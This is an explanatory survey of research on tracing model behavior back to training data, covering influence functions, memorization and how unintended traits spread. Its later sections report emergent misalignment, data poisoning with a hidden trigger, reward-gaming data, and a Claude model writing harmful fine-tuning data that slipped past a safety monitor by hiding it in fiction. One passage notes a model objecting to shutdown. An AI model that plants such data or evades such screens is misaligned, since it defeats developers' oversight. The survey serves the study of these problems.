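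Summing the separate scores of similar examples counts the same benefit twice. If two photographs are nearly identical, adding either one to the training data may help a model a lot, but adding the second after the first helps very little. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this with a term for every pair of examples. The term is positive if the two change the test loss in similar ways and negative if they work against each other.

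Suppose that removing any one of ten harmful, near-duplicate examples is predicted to lower a test loss by 0.10, and that the correction adds back 0.005 for each ordered pair of these examples, including each example paired with itself. The simple sum gives a predicted drop of 1.0. The ten examples form 10², or 100, ordered pairs, so the correction adds back 0.5 and halves the predicted drop.

Heo and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of retraining on six combinations of dataset and model. Their estimates matched retraining better than simple sums did in all six, though the largest model was a small image network. They also used the method to choose fine-tuning data for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and it gave the best results on five of seven tasks. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores did worse than choosing at random.

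Redundancy also makes common shortcuts hard to trace. If thousands of photographs show cows on grass, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, because the model can learn the same association from the others. Each photograph can therefore get a low score even if the photographs together have a large effect.

### Disagreement between methods

Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 attribution methods on seven fine-tuned language models and five tasks. Some methods used gradients, and others used the model's internal states, separate text-embedding models or overlap in wording. Methods of the same type agreed moderately on how to rank the training examples, while methods of different types agreed little, with the level of agreement varying by task.

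Some disagreement between methods is expected, because two documents can share many words without either affecting how the model predicts the other. Earlier studies had nevertheless found that different types of method did similarly well in practical uses. Schoenegger and Roth suggest that the methods may often agree on which of two examples matters more, even when their full rankings differ. Their comparison doesn't show which method is right, since that would require retraining. But it does mean that a developer needs support from another source before relying on one method's list of influential documents.

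### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own training answers, so removing one answer can change all the later ones. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) argues that an attribution method should include this effect on future data in its estimate. A calculation that replays a fixed record of the answers leaves this effect out.

In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) tested several gradient methods on a behavior with a known cause. Nautiyal first showed a 1.5-billion-parameter language model a few examples that paired one nonsense word with another. Then, early in reinforcement learning, some answers earned a bonus for containing the second word. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers made the behavior 15 to 35 percentage points less common, depending on the seed. Removing the same number of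 randomly chosen answers had no effect.

The tracing methods' rankings of training steps found the rewarded answers at more than four times the rate of chance. But ranking the steps by gradient size, without any information about the behavior, did about as well, and on two of three seeds it matched or beat the best method. Gradient size worked because the training procedure compares answers to the same prompt, and the model learns nothing when they all earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, which led to larger gradients.

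Nautiyal then used the direction of the gradient to score individual answers. With scores adjusted for the probability the model assigned to each answer, answers with the behavior ranked above those without it in 49%, 62% and 63% of comparisons on the three seeds, where chance is 50%. On a fresh set of answers from the second model, the 62% fell to 53%.

In all three seeds, the gradient at the planted word's position pointed in a similar direction to a target built from places where the word occurred in the model's own answers. When the gradient was taken over a whole answer, the many other words hid this similarity. The test covers one artificial behavior in a small model, but it suggests that attribution in reinforcement learning may work better for single words than for whole answers.

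## Which training examples turn out to be influential?

An attribution method would give fairly even scores to the replies to a survey. Each reply in an equal-probability sample of 400 has a weight of 1/400, so changing one answer from no to yes raises the estimated share by 0.25 percentage points, whoever gave it. If 100 of the 400 people cycle to work, each cyclist raises the estimate equally, so the most influential 1% of the sample (four cyclists) supplies 4% of the total upward influence.

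Training examples can differ greatly in influence. A developer who checks only a dataset's overall proportions can miss a few unusual, influential examples because they barely change those proportions. Searching for a property, such as a statement of the fact that a model recalls, also misses any influential examples that lack it.

### Pictures that a single test case depends on

The most direct measurements come from image models small enough to retrain thousands of times. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained 2,000 networks on ImageNet and 4,000 on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 categories. Each network saw a random 70% of the training pictures. The influence of training picture i on test picture j is then

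P(correct on j | i included) − P(correct on j | i left out).

About 1,400 of the ImageNet networks were trained on any given picture and 600 were not, so an estimate for one pair has a standard error of at most 2.4 percentage points. Every network helps to estimate the influence of every picture, whereas leaving out one picture at a time would have taken millions of training runs.

Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test pictures from the same category in which training on the first raised a network's chance of labeling the second correctly by at least 15 percentage points. They also required a sign that networks had memorized the training picture, which was that they labeled it correctly at least 25 percentage points more often when they had trained on it. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test pictures, or 2.9% of the test set. For 1,298 of these test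 pictures, only one training picture met both criteria. In CIFAR-100, 8.9% of the test pictures were in at least one such pair.

The researchers then retrained networks without the influential CIFAR-100 pictures, at most 1,015 of the 50,000 training pictures. Accuracy on the whole test set fell from 76.1% to 73.5%. On the 888 test pictures in the pairs, it fell from 72.1% to 45.4%, which accounts for nearly all of the overall loss. The influential pictures therefore mainly helped the networks classify the few test pictures they were paired with.

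The influential training examples also looked like the test pictures they influenced. Influences above 40 points almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken in the same session. More than 80% of the influences were smaller, and most of these came from pictures that were very similar but not from the same set.

Feldman and Zhang attribute the pattern to the long tail of rare kinds of picture in most datasets. A network can recognize a rare kind only if it has seen an example, and if there is just one example, the network has to memorize it. If a kind of picture makes up 1 in 50,000 of the population, a random training set of 50,000 will lack it 37% of the time. Sampling error that is negligible for the average can therefore determine whether a network recognizes that kind of picture at all.

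Memorization also has a drawback, because a network cannot distinguish rare but useful pictures from mislabeled ones and memorizes both. Still, the memorized pictures helped accuracy more than average. Removing the roughly 32% of ImageNet pictures with a memorization score of at least 30 points lowered accuracy by 3.4 points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number of random pictures.

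These results are more reliable than most attribution scores because they come from actually retraining the model and averaging over thousands of runs. In two separate sets of 2,000 CIFAR-100 runs, about 82% of the pairs found in one set also appeared in the other. But the method finds only cases where a single picture matters, so it would miss a shortcut that many pictures share, such as grass.

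### How influence spreads across text

For large language models, most of the evidence comes from estimates. Grosse and colleagues estimated how much 512-token stretches of pretraining text influenced particular answers. In a model with 22 billion parameters, the top 1% of these sequences accounted for 12% to 52% of the positive influence, depending on the prompt. The equivalent figure for the cycling survey is 4%. The researchers suspect their figures understate how concentrated the influence is, because many of the small positive scores may be noise that small negative scores would cancel.

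However, no single sequence came close to explaining an answer. A score of 1 means that adding another copy of the sequence would multiply the answer's probability by about 2.7. For the eight prompts that Grosse and colleagues plotted for a 52-billion-parameter model, no sequence scored above 1, and few scored above 0.1, which corresponds to an 11% increase. Many sequences influenced each answer, but a small minority mattered much more than the rest.

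The influential sequences resembled the model's answer in different ways depending on the model's size. For a question about how many clips Natalia sold in two months, a top sequence for a model with 810 million parameters was a legal text about the clips that hold an elevator cable, while the top sequences for the 52-billion-parameter model were worked solutions to other math problems. In another answer, an AI assistant objected to being shut down. The smaller model's top sequences shared strings of words with that answer, such as "continue existing", while the larger model's included a scene in which a spaceship's computer asks its crew to stay.

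In larger models, training sequences in one language also had more influence on prompts in another. The researchers translated two English prompts into Korean and Turkish, then measured how strongly the most influential English sequences for the original prompts affected the translated ones. This influence was negligible in the smallest model and grew with model size. For simple factual prompts, the most influential sequences usually contained the required information at every model size.

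Training sequences that contained the relevant information had a significant influence only if phrases related to the prompt came before phrases related to the answer. When the researchers reversed the order, the influence fell to nearly zero. A search for documents that mention two names together would count both orders equally.

The examples are suggestive, but the researchers excluded sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They do not know whether such sequences reflect errors in the method or real effects. If the effects are real, the remaining sequences make the influential training data look more relevant than it was.

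Influence can also depend on when a model sees an example. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how far each step brings a model toward its final parameters θ*:

‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²,

where θₜ and θₜ₊₁ are the parameters before and after step t. In 18 pretraining runs of Pythia models, texts about literature moved the models toward their final state more strongly early in training, and texts about science and computing did so later.

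When a 1.4-billion-parameter model was trained, about 1% of examples or fewer moved it away from its final parameters during most of the first 70,000 steps. By the end of training, at step 143,000, 8–10% did. An advantage of this measure is that it doesn't depend on any particular test question. But it can't be used to identify which examples taught the model a given behavior, because a step toward the final parameters need not improve any particular answer.

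### Learning a procedure

A model that solves a math problem might be recalling a worked answer from its training text. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for such answers among 5 million pretraining documents. They studied two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using 40 factual questions and 40 math questions for each. The math questions involved two-step arithmetic, the slope of a line or a linear equation.

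For factual questions, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the smaller model's questions and 30% of the larger model's, which were more obscure. For math questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. Some of the answers were in the collection but ranked lower. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, a search of part of the collection found documents outside the top 500 that contained steps of the calculation.

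Documents that showed how to do the calculation often ranked high. For 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and all 20 with the larger, the top 100 included a formula or computer code for the slope,

(y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁).

A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for others with different numbers. This correlation was mostly absent for factual questions and for control questions that looked like math but required no reasoning. Similar wording is therefore unlikely to explain the correlation, although part of it seemed to come from how the models laid out their steps.

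Individual documents also had less influence on math answers than on factual ones, relative to the amount of information in the answer. Ruis and colleagues conclude that developers probably don't need training text that covers every case and could focus instead on good demonstrations of procedures. This resembles the earlier finding that models learn a rare English construction partly from related ones.

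The main objection is that the 5 million documents are a small sample of the training text. If a few rare documents contained the answers and had a very large influence, the sample could easily have missed them. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for simple arithmetic, since the documents they found were clearly relevant. But they only estimated the documents' influence, and did not pretrain a model without the slope documents. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) offers some experimental support for the general idea. Training models on abstract, structured data before ordinary text improved their later learning of language, code and mathematics.

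### Passages that state a fact and passages that change a prediction

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) searched a model's entire pretraining text in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. The model had 8 billion parameters, and its pretraining text was 160 billion tokens from the web, divided into 365 million passages. For each of 5,415 facts, they compared the ten passages that scored highest on TrackStar, their gradient-based method, with the top ten from BM25, a standard keyword search.

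The researchers checked whether any of the ten retrieved passages stated the fact. They then trained the finished model for one more step on a retrieved passage and measured the change in the probability of the correct answer. They ran the same comparison on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where they already knew which ones stated each fact.

| Text searched | Passages chosen by | Facts stated in at least one of the top ten | Average change in probability after one step |
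|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia sentences | Known to state the fact | All | +0.52% |
| Wikipedia sentences | Keyword search | 77.3% | +0.41% |
| Wikipedia sentences | TrackStar | 49.6% | +0.90% |
| All pretraining text | Keyword search | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| All pretraining text | TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better than TrackStar at finding statements of a fact, but TrackStar's passages had over twice the effect on the model. Even sentences known to state the fact changed the prediction less than TrackStar's passages did. The test somewhat favors TrackStar, because gradient methods are designed to predict something close to the effect of one training step. The test also measures what a passage adds to a finished model, so a statement that taught the model a fact early in training may have little left to add. Chang and colleagues suggest this may be why TrackStar found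 fewer relevant passages for very common facts.

Many of the influential passages made an answer more likely in general. When completing a sentence about the city where Alemayehu Shumye died, the model correctly gave "Addis Ababa". The most influential passage was about a different man called Alemayehu, so the model may have guessed the city from the name. Some passages supported an answer indirectly, such as one that gave a writer's birthplace as Amsterdam when the question was about his native language. Others were noise, such as one of the top passages for a wrong answer of "English", which repeated many times that a web page was available only in English and a few other languages.

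TrackStar's top-ranked sentences stated the fact more often as models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and as they trained on more text. More capable models seem to rely more on text that supports their answers. But the gap did not close, and nobody has repeated the full search on a model as large as those leading companies now use.

### Removing a property and trying to find it again

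None of these studies of language models could check the influential examples it found against a known correct answer. Sindlinger and colleagues created one by removing sentences with a particular property from the training text. They trained one model on all the text and a second on the text without those sentences. If only the first model answered correctly, the removed sentences had made the difference. They then tested whether influence scores calculated on the first model ranked those sentences highly.

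They used GPT-2-style models trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens, and tested four points of English grammar with pairs of sentences like these:

- "There are few cars" and "There are all cars"
- "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself"
- "Which girls ran?" and "Which ran girls?"
- "I'm not playing anymore" and "I'm playing anymore"

A model passed if it gave the first sentence the higher probability. For facts, such as which country has Warsaw as its capital, the model had to prefer the right answer in three wordings. To remove a fact, the researchers deleted every sentence that named both of the things it connects. They also deleted sentences that named only one of them, unless that name was very common.

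They ranked each training sentence by its influence on the right version of a test item minus its influence on the wrong version. The subtraction cancels effects unrelated to the difference between the two versions. The table gives results for the largest text collection (5.6 billion tokens) and for a separate model trained on Wikipedia. The last column shows the average number of top-ten sentences that had the property, for the best of three influence methods.

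| Property | Accuracy with all the text | Accuracy after removal | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
| "Not … anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | Up to 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | Up to 51% |
| "Himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, 5.6-billion-token text | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

The accuracy columns show that removing the sentences brought accuracy on three of the four grammar points close to or below the 50% expected from guessing. With 1.3 billion tokens, accuracy on "himself" fell from 74.7% to 30.5%, so the second model preferred the wrong sentence in most cases. With only 68 million tokens, the first model had barely learned the rule, and removing the "himself" sentences raised accuracy slightly, from 58.1% to 61.7%.

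Accuracy on facts fell by less, partly because removal also helped with some questions. For example, a model trained without any text about Warsaw can't wrongly name it as the capital of the Czech Republic. For the Wikipedia model, 261 facts met the requirement that the first model answered correctly and the second did not.

Influence scores picked out the removed sentences in aggregate, with a few exceptions, but the last column shows that the top ten for a particular test item often consisted mostly of other sentences. For "himself", keyword search found sentences with the property every time, while the best influence method did so 30% of the time. Keyword search did as well as the best influence method on "Which girls ran?" and worse on everything else.

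The influence scores may be correct even when the figure is low, because many of the other sentences were related to the test item. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". Retraining showed that the removed sentences were necessary as a group, but other sentences may also have contributed. The experiment can't fully distinguish an error in the method from a real but indirect effect, because the researchers did not retrain without the related sentences.

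For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two things in the fact, and 19% named both. The researchers had deleted some of the sentences with one name, but these did not count as hits, so the 26% in the table is a strict measure. Fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the top ten sentences, overlapping with these groups. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute the fragments to how they scaled the scores, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

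Developers would usually do worse than the table suggests, because they often have only a model's answer, without a matching wrong version to subtract. The ranking needed that comparison to work well for "himself" and "not … anymore". Among the methods, a relative of EK-FAC was best on grammar and TrackStar was best on facts, while comparing gradients without correcting for curvature was always worst.

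The researchers used small models, trained each with a single seed, and scored only a sample of the text. They also chose properties that they expected to depend on specific examples. A broad trait such as politeness has less clear boundaries than these properties, so nobody could remove it from the text as cleanly.

### Traits and topics

The wording of a test response can distort a search for the training examples that contributed to a broad trait. In an example from *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with violent advice that also mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked the answer to training examples about legal terms, tax relief and food, which matched its incidental details.

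Concept Influence instead measures how training examples affect a trait, such as malice. Researchers can often find a direction v in a model's internal activations that corresponds to such a trait. If a(x) is the list of activations for a prompt x, the product v · a(x) measures how strongly the trait is present. Concept Influence replaces the test loss in the influence formula with this product. For the revenge question, it identified training examples about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories as influential.

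Kowal and colleagues tested the scores by retraining with fine-tuning data that were half harmless and half harmful, such as bad medical advice. Narrow training of this kind can make a model behave badly in general. Removing the highest-scoring examples always reduced the trait, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions. Influence was also very uneven. Training on only the top 10–20% of examples could produce a more malicious model than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, training on the full dataset led to a malice score of about 1 out of 100, while training on the selected examples led to scores roughly ten times as high.

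The influential examples therefore carried the trait, and their share of the data did not predict its strength. However, the datasets were artificial, and half of each was harmful by design. In a test on real conversations, roughly 2–3% of them toxic, the best result came from a simpler method that computes only v · a for each training example. Fine-tuning on the 5% of examples it rated safest gave a malice score of 0.8, compared with 2.3 for the full dataset, and both scored 67 for following instructions. All of these methods require someone to name the trait first.

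*Small edits, large models* applies attribution to a real campaign, in which volunteers called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians added sourced material about animal welfare to 115 Wikipedia articles. The researchers fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on 118 of the volunteers' edits and 118 random Wikipedia passages. They used MAGIC to score each document's influence on 80 questions about animal welfare, in five runs with different seeds.

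In every run, the ten most influential documents were all advocacy edits. Ten documents picked at random would all be edits only about once in 1,250 draws. For questions unrelated to animals but about the same companies and people, such as how many stores a supermarket has, four to six of the top ten were edits, about what chance would give.

Individual rankings varied more. One edit, about a restaurant group's slow progress in phasing out eggs from caged hens, reached the top ten in four of the five runs. The edits that repeatedly ranked high contained specific commitments, organizations and dates, while brief statements of a politician's position mostly ranked low.

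The paper concludes that a small editing campaign measurably shapes how language models handle its topics, but the experiment supports a narrower claim. The random passages were not chosen for being about animal welfare, so any text on the subject might have ranked highest, whoever wrote it. The edits also made up half of the fine-tuning documents but would be a tiny part of pretraining text. A separate test with TrackStar on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model compared edited sections with other sections of the same articles. Edits made up 68% of the top five results for animal-welfare questions and 52% for general ones, but this test measured gradient similarity and involved no retraining. Both tests concern how well a model predicts text, not what a chatbot tells its users about animals.

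## Why do language models pick up behavior that nobody meant to teach?

In November 2025, after users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly familiar, OpenAI checked the model's writing for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody had meant to teach the model to talk about goblins, and OpenAI took several months to find out why it did.

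### A reward for one personality

ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, which gave the model written instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. With GPT-5.4, mentions of goblins became even more common, and OpenAI broke them down by personality. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as other ChatGPT responses.

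The playful instructions explained part of this. To look for another cause, OpenAI compared answers the model had produced during reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't. One reward, designed to encourage the Nerdy style, stood out because it gave higher scores to the answers with creatures in 76.2% of the datasets.

OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. But as mentions of goblins rose with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion without them. For example, if the share of Nerdy answers mentioning goblins tripled from 3% to 9%, the share of other answers mentioning them might also triple, from 0.04% to 0.12%. The model uses the same parameters for every personality, and the Nerdy reward did not discourage goblins in other answers.

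The habit then got into the training data. Developers often reuse a model's own answers as examples for fine-tuning, so a tic that one round of training rewards can become something to imitate in the next. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples with goblins and gremlins, and further tics involving raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs were legitimate.)

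OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. It never offered the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. OpenAI had to add an instruction against mentioning them to its coding tool, Codex.

OpenAI's account doesn't mention the direct test, retraining a model without the reward, but the comparison of answers to the same task makes the explanation convincing. An auditor could have caught the habit at the later stage by comparing word frequencies in the fine-tuning data with those in ordinary text. But when the habit began, there was no collected dataset to audit, because the model was learning from its own answers.

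### Predicting the lessons in a preference dataset

Other training data, such as preference datasets, exist before training starts. A preference dataset contains prompts with two answers each, one marked as better. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, makes the preferred answers more likely relative to the rejected ones. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) tried to use such a dataset to predict what a model would learn from it.

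They begin with a standard result about training on reward with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best solution is

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) × e^(r(x,y)/β),

where π₀(y|x) is the starting model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose that answers with web links earn 1 more unit of reward than answers without them, and that β is 0.5. The odds of a link then rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which takes links from 10% of answers to 45%. The reward is a single number, so it combines what the raters wanted with whatever tended to accompany it. If well-sourced answers usually have links, adding a link pays off whether or not the page exists.

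Bhalla and colleagues looked for such differences before training by running the answers through the starting model. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the model's internal activity into many features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts, and grouped features that tend to occur together. Within each cluster of similar answer pairs, they measured how much more often each group appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones, then subtracted the difference found in the rest of the dataset. In a variant, they clustered the prompts instead.

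Goodfire, an interpretability company, tested the method on Dolci, an open dataset behind the OLMo models that has about 260,000 pairs, according to the company's summary, *Predictive Data Debugging*. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on these pairs and compared its answers before and after training. The predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in how much each feature of the answers changed in general, and 58% for changes tied to particular kinds of prompt. Many of these kinds of prompt make up only about 0.1% of the data, or 260 pairs. Both tests used prompts from Dolci itself, so they don't show how well the method predicts behavior on unfamiliar prompts.

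People had built the dataset carefully, but it still contained lessons they probably did not intend. In some pairs, the preferred answer complied with an unsafe request, often one presented as fiction, while the rejected answer refused. After DPO, models with 7 to 70 billion parameters refused harmful requests less often, though they also became less likely to refuse harmless ones. Llama-3.1-8B added more links when people asked for help with sensitive subjects, and nearly all of its links were invented. It also began to praise users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, a change that barely showed up in general tests of flattery.

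One cluster of prompts asked for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond and pass gas, and the smell kills the fish. The preferred answers described the scene vividly, while the rejected answers were polite refusals. After training, the model complied enthusiastically with such requests.

An auditor could easily count links, but a random sample may well miss a cluster as small as the fan fiction. An auditor who did draw one of these pairs would also have to notice that the preference is odd, which no comparison of proportions would show.

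Knowing about a lesson did not always make it possible to remove. The researchers could subtract a penalty from the reward,

r′ = r − λs,

where s measures how strongly an answer shows the unwanted concept and λ sets the size of the penalty. This was the most consistent way to restore refusals of harmful requests. But of four behaviors tied to particular prompts, only the invented links fell by a statistically reliable amount. Removing the fan-fiction pairs left some of that habit in place, and the researchers found a much larger cluster of similar stories in the data from an earlier stage of training. Suppressing one kind of formatting, such as bold type, usually reduced others too, such as tables and emoji.

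Bhalla and colleagues also deliberately trained a model to mention goblins. They rewrote answers to 5% of the prompts in the fine-tuning data to include goblins, and gave 5% of the prompts in the preference data new pairs of answers in which only the preferred one mentioned them. The model then brought up goblins in about half of its answers to unrelated test questions, ten times their share of the training examples. Goodfire reports that its method found the planted goblins, but the researchers knew what to look for, and the company is building the method into a product.

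### Bad advice that spreads to other subjects

Some narrow datasets change a model's behavior in areas they don't cover. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the first demonstration, in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment and have since produced it in many models, using bad advice, reinforcement learning and even data that look harmless. In the talk *Emergent Misalignment*, a member of the original team said the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1.

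The rate of harmful answers depends heavily on the dataset, the model and the training procedure. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions, ten times each. Another model rated each answer from 0 to 9 for how well it fitted human values, and they counted answers scoring below 3 as misaligned. More than 95% of answers were aligned before the fine-tuning, and about 45% were misaligned afterward.

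The questions ranged from what the model would do as ruler of the world to how to put out a pan of burning oil. Models gave misaligned answers more often to safety questions like the one about oil, most of which ask for advice, as the training examples did. The 45% therefore includes a lot of bad advice on new topics as well as changes in the model's apparent outlook.

A model trained on bad career advice could learn to give bad career advice or to give bad answers in general, since both fit the training data equally well. OpenAI explains the spread of bad behavior beyond the training topic by the "personas" that a model learns from text, some of them helpful and others careless or misleading. Its researchers found an internal pattern, learned from text about bad behavior, that becomes more active when a model misbehaves beyond that topic. They could make the model more aligned by weakening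 the pattern and less aligned by strengthening it.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarizes a related argument by Soligo and colleagues that the broad rule is more stable than the narrow one, reaches a lower loss, and has more influence on how a model predicts its pretraining text. The team got a model to learn only the narrow rule by adding a penalty for changing its other behavior. The model can therefore represent the narrow rule, but ordinary training doesn't favor it.

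To find which examples were responsible, Paulo and colleagues then used influence functions to estimate each example's effect on misaligned answers. They removed a fifth of the data and retrained with 12 random seeds for each selection. They compared the results with those from removing data based on WildGuard, a program that rates how harmful a text is.

| Fifth of the examples removed | Share of misaligned answers |
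|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Chosen at random | About 45% |
| Most influential | About 40% |
| Least influential | Almost 55% |
| Most harmful, according to WildGuard | About 45% |
| Least harmful, according to WildGuard | About 47% |

Dropping a random fifth of a survey's replies also leaves the estimate roughly unchanged, but dropping a fifth that all came from cyclists would change it. A surveyor can identify the cyclists, whereas every example in this dataset was bad advice, and the researchers could not find a visible property that separated the influential examples from the rest. They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, subtlety, overconfidence and the vulnerability of the user. Influential examples tended to be more clearly wrong and more overconfident, but the correlations were only moderate, and selecting examples by these ratings changed the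 results less than selecting them by influence. An example's length and the model's loss on it were weak predictors of its influence.

Dataset size was also a poor predictor of the strength of the effect. Training on a random 5% of the examples (about 295) produced slightly more misalignment than training on all 5,900. Other selections of 5% produced misalignment rates from about 20% to 60%. Part of this variation may be because some selections taught the model the narrow task better than others. A model trained on the least influential fifth gave bad advice on the original subject in just under 80% of cases, compared with about 95% for the full dataset.

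All the models tested became misaligned, but the most influential examples differed between models. For car advice, most models' influence scores had correlations of 0.3 to 0.6 with one another, and for career and educational advice some correlations were negative. Scores from different seeds of the same model had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Every example in these datasets is bad advice, so an auditor would have flagged them at once. But reading the examples would not have shown how broadly the models would generalize from them or which ones to remove.

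### The same answers under a different prompt

The models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts said the code was for educational purposes. Inoculation prompting uses this effect deliberately. When developers have to train on answers with an unwanted trait, they add an instruction that asks for the trait, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

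Bhalla and colleagues explain that the method works by leaving the model less flattery to learn. Suppose a model flatters the user in 2% of its answers about physics, and all the training answers flatter. The flattery then adds −ln 0.02, or 3.9, to the loss, and training can remove most of this by making the model more flattering in general. If an instruction to flatter already raises the probability of flattery to 80%, the flattery adds only 0.22 to the loss, so training moves the parameters less toward flattery. The model can still learn the physics.

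In their experiments with planted traits, such as cheerfulness and overconfidence, inoculation substantially reduced how often the trait appeared after training, but it did not consistently help with the weakened refusals. Other researchers found that a model trained this way can still misbehave when a later prompt resembles the inoculation prompt.

Ordinary data can make this problem worse. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on answers that gamed the stated grading criteria of small tasks. Each example included an instruction saying that the only goal was to pass the grading. Under that instruction, at most 6.7% of the fine-tuned model's answers to general questions were misaligned, compared with 4.3% for the model before fine-tuning. The researchers then kept the training set the same size but replaced 80% of it with the model's own normal answers to similar tasks, given under an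 ordinary assistant prompt. The rate of misaligned answers rose to 15.7% under the gaming instruction and was 4.5% under the ordinary prompt.

The normal answers provided the same kind of contrast as the earlier clean examples. A similar instruction that never appeared in training, and did not describe gaming, also produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time. The experiment was small, with 970 examples in each training set and three runs per condition, and the rates are the peaks each run reached during training. Still, a safety test of a model trained only on the inoculated examples would have revealed almost no problems.

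An audit of the answers alone would give the same result with or without the inoculation prompt. The auditor would have to record each prompt with its answer and know which other examples would go into the training set.

### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

In subliminal learning, a model acquires a trait from training data in which even a careful reader would find no trace of it. A teacher model with some trait, such as a fondness for owls, writes text on an unrelated subject, and a student model picks up the trait by training on that text. In the original experiments by Cloud and colleagues, which Clarke and colleagues describe, the text consisted of lists of numbers, and the effect required teacher and student to share the same starting parameters.

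A short calculation shows why the shared start can matter. Let the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. For any prompt, let g be the gradient of the student's output, so that the two outputs differ by about g·Δ. If training reduces half the squared difference between them, one step of size η moves the student by η(g·Δ)g. The part of this step that points toward the teacher is proportional to

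Δ · η(g·Δ)g = η(g·Δ)²,

which can't be negative. To a first approximation, matching the teacher on any subject moves the student closer to the teacher's parameters or has no effect. Without a shared start, Δ would not be small and the argument would fail.

Clarke and colleagues' experiments show that this can't be the whole explanation. Their teacher was Qwen3-8B with an instruction to answer in German, so its parameters were identical to the student's. The researchers kept only responses that were lists of whole numbers. These 5,000 lists were the planted examples mentioned earlier, which had an effect only once the researchers added clean ones. The planted requests all came from a user called Michael, and the student spoke German only when a prompt contained that name. For Gemma 3, a smaller model, 50,000 or more lists from the German-speaking teacher were enough without any clean data.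 Gemma never started answering in German when the researchers trained it with plain gradient descent instead of AdamW, so the training procedure mattered as well as the numbers.

The mix of data can also weaken the transfer. Clarke and colleagues cite an experiment without a trigger in which the transfer almost stopped when a quarter of the data came from an ordinary teacher. Transfer may not strictly require a shared starting point. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, mentions later results in which hidden traits passed between different base models and survived filtering and paraphrasing.

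Counting the topics or words in lists of numbers would not reveal a preference for German. If developers recorded which model wrote each example, an auditor would at least know to check that model's traits.

### Data written to pass a screen

Developers also screen training data for harmful content. At Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested whether harmful data could get past such a screen. They instructed a Claude model to write fine-tuning data that would make a small research model misaligned, and let Claude practice against a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by hiding the behavior in fiction and role-play.

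The researchers deliberately made the game one-sided. The monitor is one of several defenses, and few people who wanted to plant bad data would have a copy to practice on. But repeated practice against any screen makes it less reliable, much as repeated use does to a test set. If an attacker keeps only the examples that pass, passing is no longer much evidence that they are harmless. Lessons can also be hidden in fiction without an attacker putting them there, as the unsafe preferences in Dolci often were.

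### Can a better description predict the lesson?

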